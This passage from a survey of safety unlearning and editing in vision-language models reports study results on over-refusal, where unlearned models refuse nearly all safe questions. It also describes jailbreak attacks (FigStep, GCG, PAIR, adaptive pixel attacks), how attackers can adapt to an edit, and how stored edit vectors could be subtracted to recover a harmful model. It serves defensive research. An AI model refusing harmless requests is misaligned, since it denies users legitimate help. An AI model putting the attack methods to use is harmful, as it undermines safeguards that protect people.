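With CATA, accuracy on the first four classes stayed at 0%, and accuracy on the fifth ended at 2%. With plain averaging, accuracy on the first class rose from 0% back up to 16%, and accuracy on the fifth fell only from 90% to 34%.

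Sign conflict may not explain all of this difference, because plain averaging also dilutes each edit. In the example, it halves the third entry from 0.4 to 0.2, although the two vectors do not conflict there. Each additional request dilutes the earlier ones further. Accuracy on retained classes rose from 55.8% after the first request to 57.8% after the fifth, which is consistent with the combined edit getting weaker. CATA avoids both dilution and conflict, so comparing it with plain averaging does not separate the two effects.

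On the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, the average change with CATA was 1.6 points, because accuracy on the fourth class rose from 0% to 8% after the fifth request. That is four pictures, as ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. Gradient ascent averaged 4.4 points and reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 6%. CATA also affected classes before anyone asked to remove them. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on the fifth class fell from 90% to 66% after the first four requests.

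CATA's benchmarks contain ordinary objects, not unsafe content. To use CATA on unsafe content, a developer would train a copy of the model to match harmful images and captions better, then store the reversed difference between the copy's weights and the original weights. Anyone who obtained the original weights and a stored vector could subtract the vector and recover much of the more harmful copy.

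*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) extends merging to generative VLMs and tests it on the 100 requests of ICU-Bench. By the end of the sequence, the return of forgotten content measured 1.12 points with merging and 5.45 with the gradient-based method MMUnlearner. Drift in retained knowledge measured 1.10 points with merging and 6.82 with MMUnlearner. The neuron-pruning method MANU also scored low on the content to be forgotten, but mainly because its performance on everything else had collapsed.

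## Damage to harmless requests

A general collapse like MANU's is easy to detect, but damage limited to harmless requests that resemble the removed content is harder to notice. Requests for ways to open a stuck jar and ways to break into a house both call for a list of steps, and the answers share many ordinary verbs. A model probably uses many of the same weights for both, so an edit that suppresses the break-in answer can also damage the jar answer. General benchmarks contain few harmless requests this similar to the removed content, so a model can fail on such requests and still score well.

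### Refusing safe questions after unlearning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEraser*, built a dataset for removing harmful knowledge from generative VLMs. It has 3,000 images and 28,800 question-answer pairs in six categories, including weapons, violence and violations of privacy. The pairs form three sets of equal size:

- The forget set holds harmful questions about harmful images, with the harmful answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave.
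- The retain set holds harmless questions about the same subjects and images.
- The "prompt decouple" set joins the forget set's questions to harmless images.

The researchers applied four unlearning methods to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set, while gradient difference and the KL method also train it to preserve its behaviour on the retain set. Preference optimisation (PO) trains the model to answer the forget set's questions with stock refusals. All four methods cut the attack success rate from over 60% to below 3%.

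To measure damage to harmless requests, Chen and colleagues defined the safe answer refusal rate (SARR), the share of forget-set questions that a model refuses when they are paired with harmless pictures. It was 0% for the original models and between 98.6% and 100% after unlearning. The researchers call this over-forgetting and infer that the models had learned to react to the questions instead of forgetting the harmful knowledge.

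Their remedy is a third loss term, which trains the model to give its original answers on the prompt decouple set:

L = −a L_forget + b L_retain + c L_decouple

The table shows the results for the 7B model. The general score is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Method | General score | With the new loss | SARR | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | – | 0% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 15.3 | 28.2 | 100% | 28.5% |
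| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 50.7 | 100% | 28.0% |
| KL | 37.7 | 58.3 | 100% | 28.9% |
| PO | 63.7 | 64.4 | 100% | 30.3% |

PO shows most clearly that general benchmarks can miss this damage. The general score fell by less than a point, yet the model refused every safe pair. The new loss lowered SARR by 66 to 73 percentage points across the two models, less than the 79.5% reduction reported in the paper's abstract, and ASR stayed below 6%. However, this improvement depends on the balance between the weights a, b and c. When the researchers tripled a and cut b and c to a third of their values in gradient difference, SARR returned to 100%.

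SARR is an imperfect measure because some of the questions are harmful whatever the picture shows. For example, some ask for hurtful remarks about the people in a picture, or how to film someone secretly with a gadget. A safe model should refuse these, so the original model's 0% partly reflects poor safety, and some of the remaining refusals may be correct. SARR also seems to count nonsense as refusal. After gradient ascent, the 7B model gave meaningless answers to the harmful questions and refused none of them, but its SARR was 100%.

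### Knowledge holes

Damage can also reach questions outside the forget set. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) studied this in text-only models in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. A knowledge hole is a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. The researchers wrote harmless questions around keywords from the removed text.

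One tested method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but 45.7% of the answers to questions on neighbouring topics received the lowest score, 1 out of 10. The model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

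Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7% on a second set of questions. A search algorithm had generated many questions and kept those on which the unlearned model produced gibberish, so this figure does not estimate how often users would encounter such failures.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests generative VLMs for the same problem. The researchers started from harmful answers in SafeEraser's forget set. GPT-4o extracted either the overall framework of an answer or short phrases such as "fill A with B", and replaced the harmful content with placeholders. It then wrote a new prompt that used the pattern for a harmless purpose. To vary the topics, the researchers paired 15 domains, such as cooking and home repairs, with 10 kinds of task.

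The prompts take four forms: filling in an answer template, reusing set phrases, continuing a list of steps, and adding to a list of methods. In one prompt of the last form, the user has considered smashing a jar's lid with a wooden spoon and prying the rim with a butter knife, and wants other ideas. Each form has 100 prompts with an explicit instruction about format and 100 without. The researchers checked all 800 by hand.

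They then used each unlearning method to train low-rank additions to two models, on 6,128 examples from SafeEraser and the same number of harmless examples from ScienceQA. GPT-4o rated the answers to the 800 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The table's last two columns give the refusal rate and the average rating on those prompts. NPO is negative preference optimisation. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, and VizWiz uses questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

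| Model | Method | ASR | MM-Vet | POPE | VizWiz | Refused | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 65.0% | 23.8 | 84.7 | 39.6 | 1.3% | 7.17 |
| | KL | 60.3% | 24.2 | 84.2 | 42.7 | 0.8% | 2.85 |
| | NPO | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| | PO | 5.4% | 23.4 | 82.6 | 29.1 | 32.5% | 3.96 |
| | RMU | 0% | 25.3 | 84.5 | 31.7 | 2.9% | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 17.0% | 47.3 | 86.2 | 43.9 | 3.5% | 7.19 |
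| | KL | 24.8% | 53.1 | 80.4 | 42.5 | 3.7% | 7.13 |
| | NPO | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 1.02 |
| | PO | 5.6% | 56.9 | 80.4 | 42.5 | 30.5% | 2.67 |
| | RMU | 0% | 44.3 | 79.0 | 42.9 | 6.9% | 1.19 |

With RMU, LLaVA kept its scores on MM-Vet and POPE, but its rating on the harmless prompts fell almost to the minimum. It refused fewer than 3% of these prompts, so counting refusals alone would also have missed the damage. LLaVA's VizWiz score did show some of the damage, falling by a fifth with RMU and a quarter with PO. Qwen's VizWiz score fell by less than two points with either method.

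You and colleagues conclude that standard methods remove harmful behaviour and largely preserve general ability but leave severe weaknesses. Only PO and RMU fit that description. KL barely lowered LLaVA's ASR and raised Qwen's, and NPO reduced every general score to zero, a failure that any benchmark would reveal. Qwen's general scores may also contain errors, because KL and PO match to two decimal places on both POPE and VizWiz.

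### Why the holes appear

Each comparison uses the same model before and after unlearning, so unlearning caused the losses. The researchers attribute them to the forget loss penalising everything in a harmful answer, including ordinary phrasing that thousands of harmless answers also use. The KL result on LLaVA fits this account. The model still answered most harmful requests, but its rating fell to 2.85, so the damage was not just a result of forgetting harmful content.

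The choice of retain set may explain part of the damage. SafeEraser's retain set covers the same subjects and images as its harmful questions, but You and colleagues replaced it with science questions chosen to be far from the harmful content. As a result, nothing in the training preserved the model's answers to harmless questions similar to those in the forget set. Repeating the experiment with SafeEraser's retain set would show how much of the damage comes from this choice.

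Another experiment with the researchers' own method varied the weight of the loss that protects the retain set. LLaVA's rating was 3.24 at a weight of 200 and 7.07 at 600. ASR was zero at both weights, and the MM-Vet score barely changed (24.8 and 25.4) despite the large change in rating. At 1,800, ASR rose to 66.7%. Stronger protection can therefore reduce the damage to harmless requests, but too much of it prevents the model from forgetting the unsafe behaviour.

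### A repair that works on one of two models

Retraining an unlearned model on the questions it now fails can bring back harmful answers. When Ko and colleagues did this with an unlearned version of Mistral-7B, the average score on neighbouring questions rose from 3.5 to above 7, but the share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with one training loss and to 90% with another. A new search also found further failures.

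You and colleagues instead try to prevent the holes during unlearning. Their method, SPAR (selective protection with anchored regularization), adds two parts to RMU. One part stops the forget loss from acting on generic phrasing. It runs each harmful answer through a frozen copy of the model, fine-tuned on the retain set, and finds the k directions that account for most of the activations. The researchers assume that these directions carry sentence structure and that the remaining ones carry the content. If h_j is the activation at token j in the model under training and v_r is one of these directions, SPAR computes the forget loss on:

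h_j − Σ_r w_jr (h_j · v_r) v_r

The weight w_jr runs from 0 to 1 and is largest for the tokens that point most strongly along v_r. The default k is 2. The directions must come from a frozen copy of the model. When they came from the model being trained, the attack success rate stayed at 70.8%, probably because training could shift harmful content into the protected directions.

The other part trains the model on the ordinary words of the same harmful answers, such as "follow these steps", without the harmful details. SPAR masks names, numbers and most content words, and replaces the picture with a blank one.

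On LLaVA, SPAR reached an attack success rate (ASR) of zero and a rating of 7.07, close to the original 7.17, with MM-Vet at 25.4 and VizWiz at 37.9. This is a large improvement over RMU, but the test favours SPAR because the 800 prompts reuse phrasing from the forget set's answers, and SPAR trains on that phrasing. The result does not show that questions with a similar subject or picture are safe from damage. The researchers leave damage to visual recognition to future work, such as whether unlearning weapons makes a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

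SPAR made Qwen2.5-VL-3B less safe, raising ASR from 17% to 80.3%. The protected directions seem responsible, since ASR was 18.7% with none, 43% with one and 80.3% with two. No version tested on Qwen brought ASR below the unedited model's 17%. You and colleagues suggest that Qwen's activation vectors, which are half as long as LLaVA's, do not separate structure from content well enough, and that SPAR wrongly treated the model's refusals as generic phrasing. Training on the wording of compliant answers may also have weakened refusals.

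### When the harm lies in a relation

A combination of harmless things can be harmful, as in a picture of a child drinking wine. Removing "child" or "wine" from the model would damage its responses to many harmless inputs, and removing "drinking" would damage even more. *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing only the combination.

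They write the target as an object-relation-object triple, here child–drinking–wine, and place it in a small graph with the neighbours to preserve. These include each object alone, the same relation with other objects (an adult drinking wine), and the same objects in another relation (a child next to a wine bottle). They then train low-rank additions to the model's attention and projection layers with this loss:

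L = L_unsafe + a L_objects + b L_relations + c L_unrelated + d L_consistency + e L_reworded

L_unsafe lowers the similarity between pictures and captions of the target, and L_reworded does the same for paraphrased captions. The next three terms preserve the single objects, the safe relations and unrelated concepts. L_consistency keeps the model close to the original. The coefficients a to e set the balance between the terms.

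The experiment used only CLIP, despite the paper's title. The target, a child eating a hamburger, was a harmless stand-in for unsafe content, and the pictures and captions were AI-generated. For paraphrased descriptions of the target, CLIP's similarity score fell from 0.30 to −0.39. The table shows the side effects on four kinds of harmless pair.

| Harmless pair | Similarity before | After | Change |
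|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.282 | 0.343 | +0.061 |
| New safe relation | 0.216 | 0.261 | +0.045 |
| New safe object | 0.287 | 0.298 | +0.012 |
| New neutral relation | 0.322 | 0.275 | −0.047 |

Anilkumar and colleagues call these changes minimal, and they are small compared with the change in the target. But CLIP ranks items by small differences in similarity. The four original scores span only 0.11, so a shift of 0.05 could easily change which item comes first. The researchers leave to future work the classification and retrieval tests that would show whether this happens.

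The researchers' examples of preserved content are also easy tests: a happy child, a hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower. A child holding a hamburger without eating it would be a harder test, because only the relation between child and hamburger differs from the target. The researchers propose a future benchmark for such close cases.

### What a fair utility test should contain

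Any utility test should include general tasks because they reveal broad damage, such as UWM's 11-point loss of classification accuracy or the collapse after an EVA edit to a random image token. Some of these tasks should require free-form answers. Ko and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions can overestimate how much ability a model retains, since it may pick the right option but be unable to write a coherent reply.

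The test also needs harmless requests that resemble the forget set, with separate sets for similar subjects, similar phrasing and similar-looking pictures. Researchers found Safe-CLIP's worse behaviour on safe queries, for instance, by comparing safe and unsafe versions of the same scene. Ideally, an independent team would write these requests, so that the repaired model isn't trained on the same patterns used to test it.

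The remaining harmless requests contain alarming words or images. XSTest covers alarming words, but only in text. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) pair harmless instructions with harmful pictures in *DUAL-Bench* and find that models tend either to refuse outright or to produce dangerous content. A test therefore has to check both whether the model refused and what its answer contains.

Results from text-only requests do not reliably hold for requests with images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, added a blank image to harmless and harmful requests. This clearly changed how readily the models refused in 17 of 22 settings, making them more likely to refuse in 10 and less likely in 7. Tests of an edited model should therefore use the same harmless requests with no image, a blank image and a real image.

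The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal with VLGuard's list of stock phrases, which also contains expressions such as "self-care" and "harm reduction" that occur in helpful answers. The paper therefore treats its rates as upper bounds. A phrase list cannot detect the nonsense that RMU produced, so the test also needs a rating of answer quality.

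The table compares the utility tests for five edits.

| Edit | General tasks | Near neighbours | Alarming but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWM | 17 classification tasks | Safe versions of unsafe scenes | – |
| EVA | MM-Vet-v2, MMMU, MMStar | – | – |
| Knowledge Vector Weakening | Real faces and real-world questions | Other invented people | – |
| SLUG | GQA, MMBench, MME | Other celebrities | – |
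| Safety-neuron training | MM-Vet, mathematics | – | XSTest, text only |

None of the five includes harmless requests with alarming pictures. Studies that make a model forget people often test near neighbours, because other people are an obvious comparison, but studies that strengthen refusal usually don't. This gap is most serious for EVA, because Wang and colleagues tie refusals to particular words and image tokens.

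## Whether an edit holds for new and adversarial inputs

A developer fits an edit to a limited set of harmful examples, but the edited model will receive many other inputs. A request may come as a picture when all the examples were text, or involve a kind of harm the examples left out. An attacker may also design an input to defeat the edited model. Edits often carry over to inputs unlike their examples, though how far varies widely between models and tests. There is much less evidence about attacks designed to defeat an edited model.

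### Unlearning from text alone

Text examples are easier to collect than pictures and take less compute to train on. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues argued in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), republished later that year as *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, that text examples can also be sufficient. They reasoned that the same language model writes a generative VLM's answers whatever the input, so if text examples teach it not to produce harmful answers, it should also withhold them when a request comes with a picture.

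The researchers trained low-rank additions to the language models inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B and froze everything else. Training minimised this loss:

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is the standard training loss on harmful answers, so the minus sign makes those answers less likely. L_refuse trains the model to decline the same requests. L_keep penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

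For comparison, they applied the same loss to FigStep, whose pictures contain harmful requests as written text. They also fine-tuned other copies to refuse, without the L_harm term. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR), as judged by the classifier Llama Guard, on two sets of attacks that combine pictures and text.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV | Training time |
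|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, FigStep pictures | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep pictures | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV pictures | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Text unlearning worked best and took about a sixth of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at 68%. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, text unlearning cut the attack success rate to about 2% on both collections.

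These results are good evidence that text unlearning can transfer. They are weak evidence that pictures add nothing, because FigStep is a small collection in a single style, while the text examples covered many kinds of harm. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the range of harms matters more than whether the examples include pictures. When they fine-tuned the model on the more varied JailBreakV pictures, it did almost as well on Jailbreak in Pieces as it did after text unlearning. They did not try unlearning with those pictures.

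Some of the test requests also make transfer easy. One asks how to get the objects in a picture onto a plane without detection, so the text alone reveals the bad intent. A harmless question about a harmful picture would be a harder test.

### Transfer in both directions

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used the same loss to test transfer from text to pictures and from pictures to text. They chose three older models that feed pictures to the language model in different ways. LLaVA-1.5-7B passes on every visual token, InstructBLIP-7B compresses each picture into 32 tokens, and IDEFICS-9B adds attention layers throughout the language model to bring in the picture.

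To test transfer from text to pictures, the researchers trained models on 1,500 harmful text examples and tested them on 500 FigStep pictures. Llama Guard flagged fewer than 0.5% of each model's answers, which supports the 2024 claim. To test the opposite direction, they trained models on 1,500 jailbreaks with pictures, then asked 72 typed questions about 12 subjects that those jailbreaks covered. The table shows what share of the answers to these questions Llama Guard flagged, and what share contained no stock refusal phrase.

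| Model | Flagged before | Flagged after | No refusal phrase before | No refusal phrase after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.1% | 13.9% | 73.6% | 40.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 15.3% | 2.8% | 95.2% | 3.1% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 31.9% | 9.7% | 100% | 31.9% |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers less well from pictures to text than from text to pictures. But they used different training data and tests for the two directions, so the data may explain part of the gap. They attribute the differences between models to how each combines pictures with text. That is plausible, but the models also have different vision encoders and training histories.

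Training on text also protected the models against pictures less reliably than FigStep suggested. On FigStep, the text-trained models gave almost no unsafe answers. The researchers also tested them on new pictures that, like FigStep's, contained written requests, but in 11 different styles. Llama Guard flagged 16.3% of LLaVA's answers, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's.

The paper also reports that these pictures recovered 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviour, but those figures are the shares of answers without a stock refusal phrase, and such answers can be nonsense or harmless. The results for this test also omit the models' scores before unlearning, so they can't show how much of the behaviour returned. On the other hand, Llama Guard probably flagged too few answers. When three people judged a sample, the classifier had missed 49% of the unsafe answers overall and 74% of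 those from unlearned models.

### Choosing weights for better transfer

Balaji and colleagues then tried to improve transfer by training fewer weights. Their method, CrossInf, scores each matrix in each layer by how strongly training on the forget set would affect a small set of examples in the other form. It then trains only the highest-scoring 30% to 50% of matrices. CrossInf uses the extra examples to choose the matrices but never trains the model on them.

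After unlearning from pictures, 13.9% of LLaVA's answers to typed questions were flagged with ordinary unlearning, compared with 1.4% with CrossInf. CrossInf reduced the share to zero for the other two models. LLaVA's share of answers without a refusal phrase was slightly higher with CrossInf, at 43.1% compared with 40.3%. The researchers say many of these answers were incoherent but harmless, though Llama Guard's high miss rate on unlearned models makes this hard to confirm.

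On the new pictures with writing, CrossInf reduced flagged answers to zero in all three models. The best reported shares of answers without a refusal phrase were 47.1% for LLaVA, 13.5% for InstructBLIP and 3.8% for IDEFICS. But the researchers used the results of this test to choose the proportion of matrices for each model. With the proportions from the main experiments, the shares were 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, and InstructBLIP did worse than with ordinary unlearning (57.7%). The improvement on IDEFICS therefore looks fairly solid, but the evidence for the other two models is mixed.

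The experiments also compared training different parts of each model on pictures. Only training that included the language model affected answers to typed questions. Training the vision encoder or the connecting layers alone had no effect, as expected, because a typed question without a picture does not depend on the vision encoder.

### Combining text and pictures in the forget set

A developer can train on both text and pictures. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared several versions of each example from the VLGuard safety dataset, including the original picture with its question and a text-only version with a description in place of the picture. They then used negative preference optimisation (NPO) to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on different combinations of these versions. The table shows how often the model refused or gave an irrelevant answer. This rate should be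 high for unsafe requests and low for safe ones.

| Forget examples | Unsafe requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 341 with pictures only | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 with pictures and text | 35.3% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 with text only | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| 500 with pictures and text, 500 with text only | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| 500 with pictures and text, 1,000 with text only | 97.5% | 35.1% |

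Text was more effective for unlearning unsafe answers. The paper's case for mixtures is less clear on this dataset, because text alone worked better than an equal mixture when each had 1,000 examples in total. The mixture that reached 97.5% had 1,500 examples, and it made the model refuse or sidestep more than a third of safe requests.

A second dataset provides better evidence for mixing text-only examples with ones that include pictures. The researchers taught LLaVA to classify how harmful memes about COVID-19 were, then tried to make it forget some of those judgements. With 250 text-only examples, accuracy on the memes to be forgotten was 71.4%. With 150 text-only examples and 50 with pictures, it fell to 22.7%. The harm in a meme often depends on how the picture and words combine, so a text description may leave out what the model needs to forget.

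Yao and colleagues also developed ModRoute, a method for choosing which examples to convert to text. It converts those whose training loss depends most strongly on the pixels. When ModRoute converted half the VLGuard examples, the model refused or sidestepped 97.6% of unsafe requests and 30.5% of safe ones. The best random mixture, with 75% of examples converted, achieved 96.1% and 31.4%, so ModRoute's advantage was small. Converting either none or all of the examples left the rate for unsafe requests at only about 46%.

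### What decides whether forgetting carries over

Factual knowledge shows the opposite pattern to harmful answers. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on facts about 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects. They asked each question in two forms, so a question about where Taylor Swift was born either named her or showed her picture. They applied four unlearning methods to models from the Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision families and used different pictures for training and testing.

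Unlearning from text alone transferred poorly to questions with pictures, while unlearning from pictures and text together also worked on text-only questions. This comparison of the two directions is cleaner than the one by Balaji and colleagues because its paired questions differ only in how they identify the subject.

The difference probably comes from what the training suppresses. Unlearning harmful answers makes the model less likely to give harmful instructions and more likely to refuse. Those instructions are much the same whether the request was typed or drawn, so the change can work for both. Text training to suppress a fact about a person, however, may only weaken the link between the person's name and the fact. A photograph can still lead the model to the fact through the person's face, which the training never used.

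Transfer also depends on what the picture contains. A model can read a written request in a picture and process it much as it would typed text, although Balaji and colleagues found that this depends on the style of the writing. Transfer is harder when the picture shows a harmful scene without words. Li and colleagues found that refusal of such scenes did not depend on a small, identifiable set of neurons, so an edit to the neurons involved in refusing text may miss much of what the model uses to refuse scenes.

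### From one category of harm to another

An edit fitted to examples of hacking may or may not help against requests for chemical weapons. Wang and colleagues tested this with EVA, which makes selected words and image tokens trigger a refusal. They edited LLaVA-1.5-7B using harmful requests from one of HarmBench's six categories at a time, which include cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. They then measured the attack success rate in all six using Hades, an attack that hides harmful intent in a picture. They ran a similar test on the text-only Llama-2-7B.

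The researchers report that an edit for one category also lowered the attack success rate in others. To explain this, they plotted the keys, the vectors that EVA uses to recognise harmful inputs. Keys from different categories and datasets overlapped, which would allow the edit to transfer.

However, the plots include only harmful inputs. If the keys of harmless requests lie in the same region, the edit may transfer because it makes the model refuse many things. EVA's good scores on general tests show that the edited model doesn't refuse nearly everything, but it could still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. To support the claim that EVA recognises malicious intent, researchers would need to repeat the single-category edits and measure how often the model refuses similar harmless requests.

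### From one channel to another

Harmful content in a picture can appear as a scene, as writing, or as both. Wang and colleagues fitted four versions of EVA to different parts of their calibration pictures and tested them on MM-SafetyBench. For "Writing only", the calibration pictures contained only words. For "Writing in a scene", they contained both words and a scene, but EVA could select only an image token that covered the words. Of the other two versions, one used pictures that contained only a scene, and the other used pictures that contained both but let EVA select only an image token that covered the scene.

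| Model | Edit fitted to | Scene | Writing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No edit | 11% | 40% | 51% |
| | Writing only | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| | Writing in a scene | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| | Scene only | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| | Scene beside writing | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| | Full EVA | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | No edit | 14% | 48% | 48% |
| | Writing only | 13% | 2% | 39% |
| | Writing in a scene | 10% | 4% | 27% |
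| | Scene only | 3% | 36% | 16% |
| | Scene beside writing | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| | Full EVA | 3% | 6% | 3% |

The edit fitted only to writing stopped every attack on Qwen that used writing alone. But when the picture also contained a scene, 40% of attacks succeeded, down from 51% before the edit. The scene alone cannot easily explain this, because attacks that used only a scene succeeded 10% of the time. The scene probably changes how the model represents the nearby words, so their keys no longer match the ones EVA edited, and the edit fails on the kind of writing it was fitted to.

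For edits to writing, calibration pictures that combined both elements lowered ASR on combined attacks from 40% to 25% in Qwen and from 39% to 27% in InternVL. For edits to scenes, they helped InternVL much more than Qwen. Wang and colleagues infer that EVA learns from the context around the selected token.

They also conclude that each edit mainly affects the source of harm it targets. This holds for edits that target writing, which did little against scenes. It is less accurate for edits that target scenes, which also cut the success of attacks that use only writing by more than half on Qwen.

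The four partial versions apparently leave out EVA's edits to typed words. Those edits alone lowered ASR on combined attacks to well below the results for writing only. Full EVA performs well because it covers both typed words and pictures that combine a scene with writing. Protection is likely to be weaker against a form of attack that the calibration set leaves out.

### Relying on superficial cues

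Safety fine-tuning can also depend on accidental features of its examples. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 80% of the safe questions in VLGuard began with "what", while some other opening words, such as "share", appeared only in unsafe requests. A model trained on this data could learn to react to the opening word instead of the harmful content.

The researchers compared fine-tuning to two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. Neither method trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so both should create a weaker link between a request's opening words and refusal. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard requests with their original wording and with the opening word changed.

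| Training | ASR, original | ASR, changed | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

When requests were reworded to introduce a misleading cue, the fine-tuned model answered over half the harmful ones and refused nearly all the harmless ones. The increase in attack success rate (ASR) is partly due to scoring, because an attack counted as successful if any of three reworded versions worked, while the original wording got one attempt. With one reworded version, ASR was 24.7%, still much higher than the 0.2% for the original wording. Rewordings that did not introduce the misleading cue had little effect.

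Unlearning was much less sensitive than fine-tuning to the opening word. Its advantage was smaller on SPA-VL, a dataset that none of the methods trained on. With the original wording, the fine-tuned model had a lower attack success rate on SPA-VL (14.3%) than the unlearning methods NPO (18.5%) and RMU (17.7%). When the opening word changed, its rate rose to 37.7%, compared with 24.2% for NPO and 22.6% for RMU.

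Chen and colleagues found that after RMU, 94.0% of the answers to harmful VLGuard requests were irrelevant and only 4.8% were refusals. A model that gives irrelevant answers may still have the harmful knowledge, so unlearning may not have removed it directly, as they describe.

Irrelevant answers also make the over-refusal figures harder to interpret. The last two columns of the table count only refusals, so they could miss the poor answers to harmless prompts that You and colleagues found after RMU. Scores on four general question-answering tests fell by less than two points, but those tests may not detect this damage either.

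EVA also ties refusals to particular words, but it chooses words that make a request harmful, such as "hack", which an attacker cannot replace as easily as an opening word. In text-only tests on Vicuna-7B, the edit reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rephrases requests, from 80% to 8%. A test that changed only the opening words would show whether EVA avoids the weakness found in fine-tuning.

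### Why old adversarial inputs overstate robustness

Rephrased requests and images containing text can work as attacks on many models. Other attacks use inputs tailored to one model's exact weights. If a developer then edits those weights, such an input may stop working even though a slightly different one would succeed. A test that reuses only the old inputs cannot detect that the edited model is still vulnerable.

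Let θ be the original weights and θ' the edited ones. Let x be the best adversarial input against the original model and x' the best one against the edited model, within the same limits on what an attacker may change. Then:

success of x' against θ' ≥ success of x against θ'

The inequality holds because anyone attacking the edited model could also use x, so their best input must work at least as well as x. A carried-over test measures how well x works on the edited model (the right-hand side), but a developer needs to know how well the best input works (the left-hand side). An adaptive test gets closer to this by building new inputs against the edited model, though its search may miss the best one.

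Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on EVA. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with ADV-16, which changes the pixels of a picture, and five text-only models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over four collections of harmful requests.

| Model | Before edit | After edit, old inputs | After edit, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
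| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On LLaVA, the edit appeared to block every old picture, but one in eight new ones succeeded. The edit still prevented about four fifths of the original attacks. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose similarly, from 1.2% on old pictures to 11.3% on new ones. Both Llama models remained almost fully protected. Llama-2-7B's rate was slightly lower on new inputs, which can happen because the search does not always find the strongest attack.

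These adaptive tests were limited. For the text-only models, the researchers used the same attack settings as on the originals, so the results do not show what an attacker could achieve with more effort or a strategy designed around EVA. Among VLMs, they tested only LLaVA-1.5-7B adaptively, with one type of image attack. They explain that their other image attacks do not depend on the target model, and that only LLaVA supported the pixel-based attack reliably in their experiments.

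EVA's near-perfect results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B come entirely from inputs that nobody had adapted to the edited models. The ADV-16 pictures were made for the original LLaVA, and even before the edit they succeeded against Qwen only 8% to 18% of the time, depending on the collection.

Attackers can also adapt to an edit without using the model's weights, by trying other layouts or styles of writing and keeping whatever works. The new styles of writing that Balaji and colleagues tried suggest how much this can matter. EVA's results on fixed collections such as FigStep could therefore be too optimistic.

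EVA and VLGuard fine-tuning both had an ASR of zero for LLaVA on the old ADV-16 pictures. Wang and colleagues report results on new pictures only for EVA, so it is unclear which method is more robust to this attack.

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen and colleagues also tested the GCG attack, using text optimised against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack succeeded 72.9% of the time on that model, 5.5% after fine-tuning, 3.9% after unlearning with NPO and 2.3% after unlearning with RMU. They conclude that unlearning remains robust to GCG. But they reused the same text for every model, so the result shows only that all three kinds of training disrupted an attack optimised for the original model.

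### Adversarial examples during unlearning

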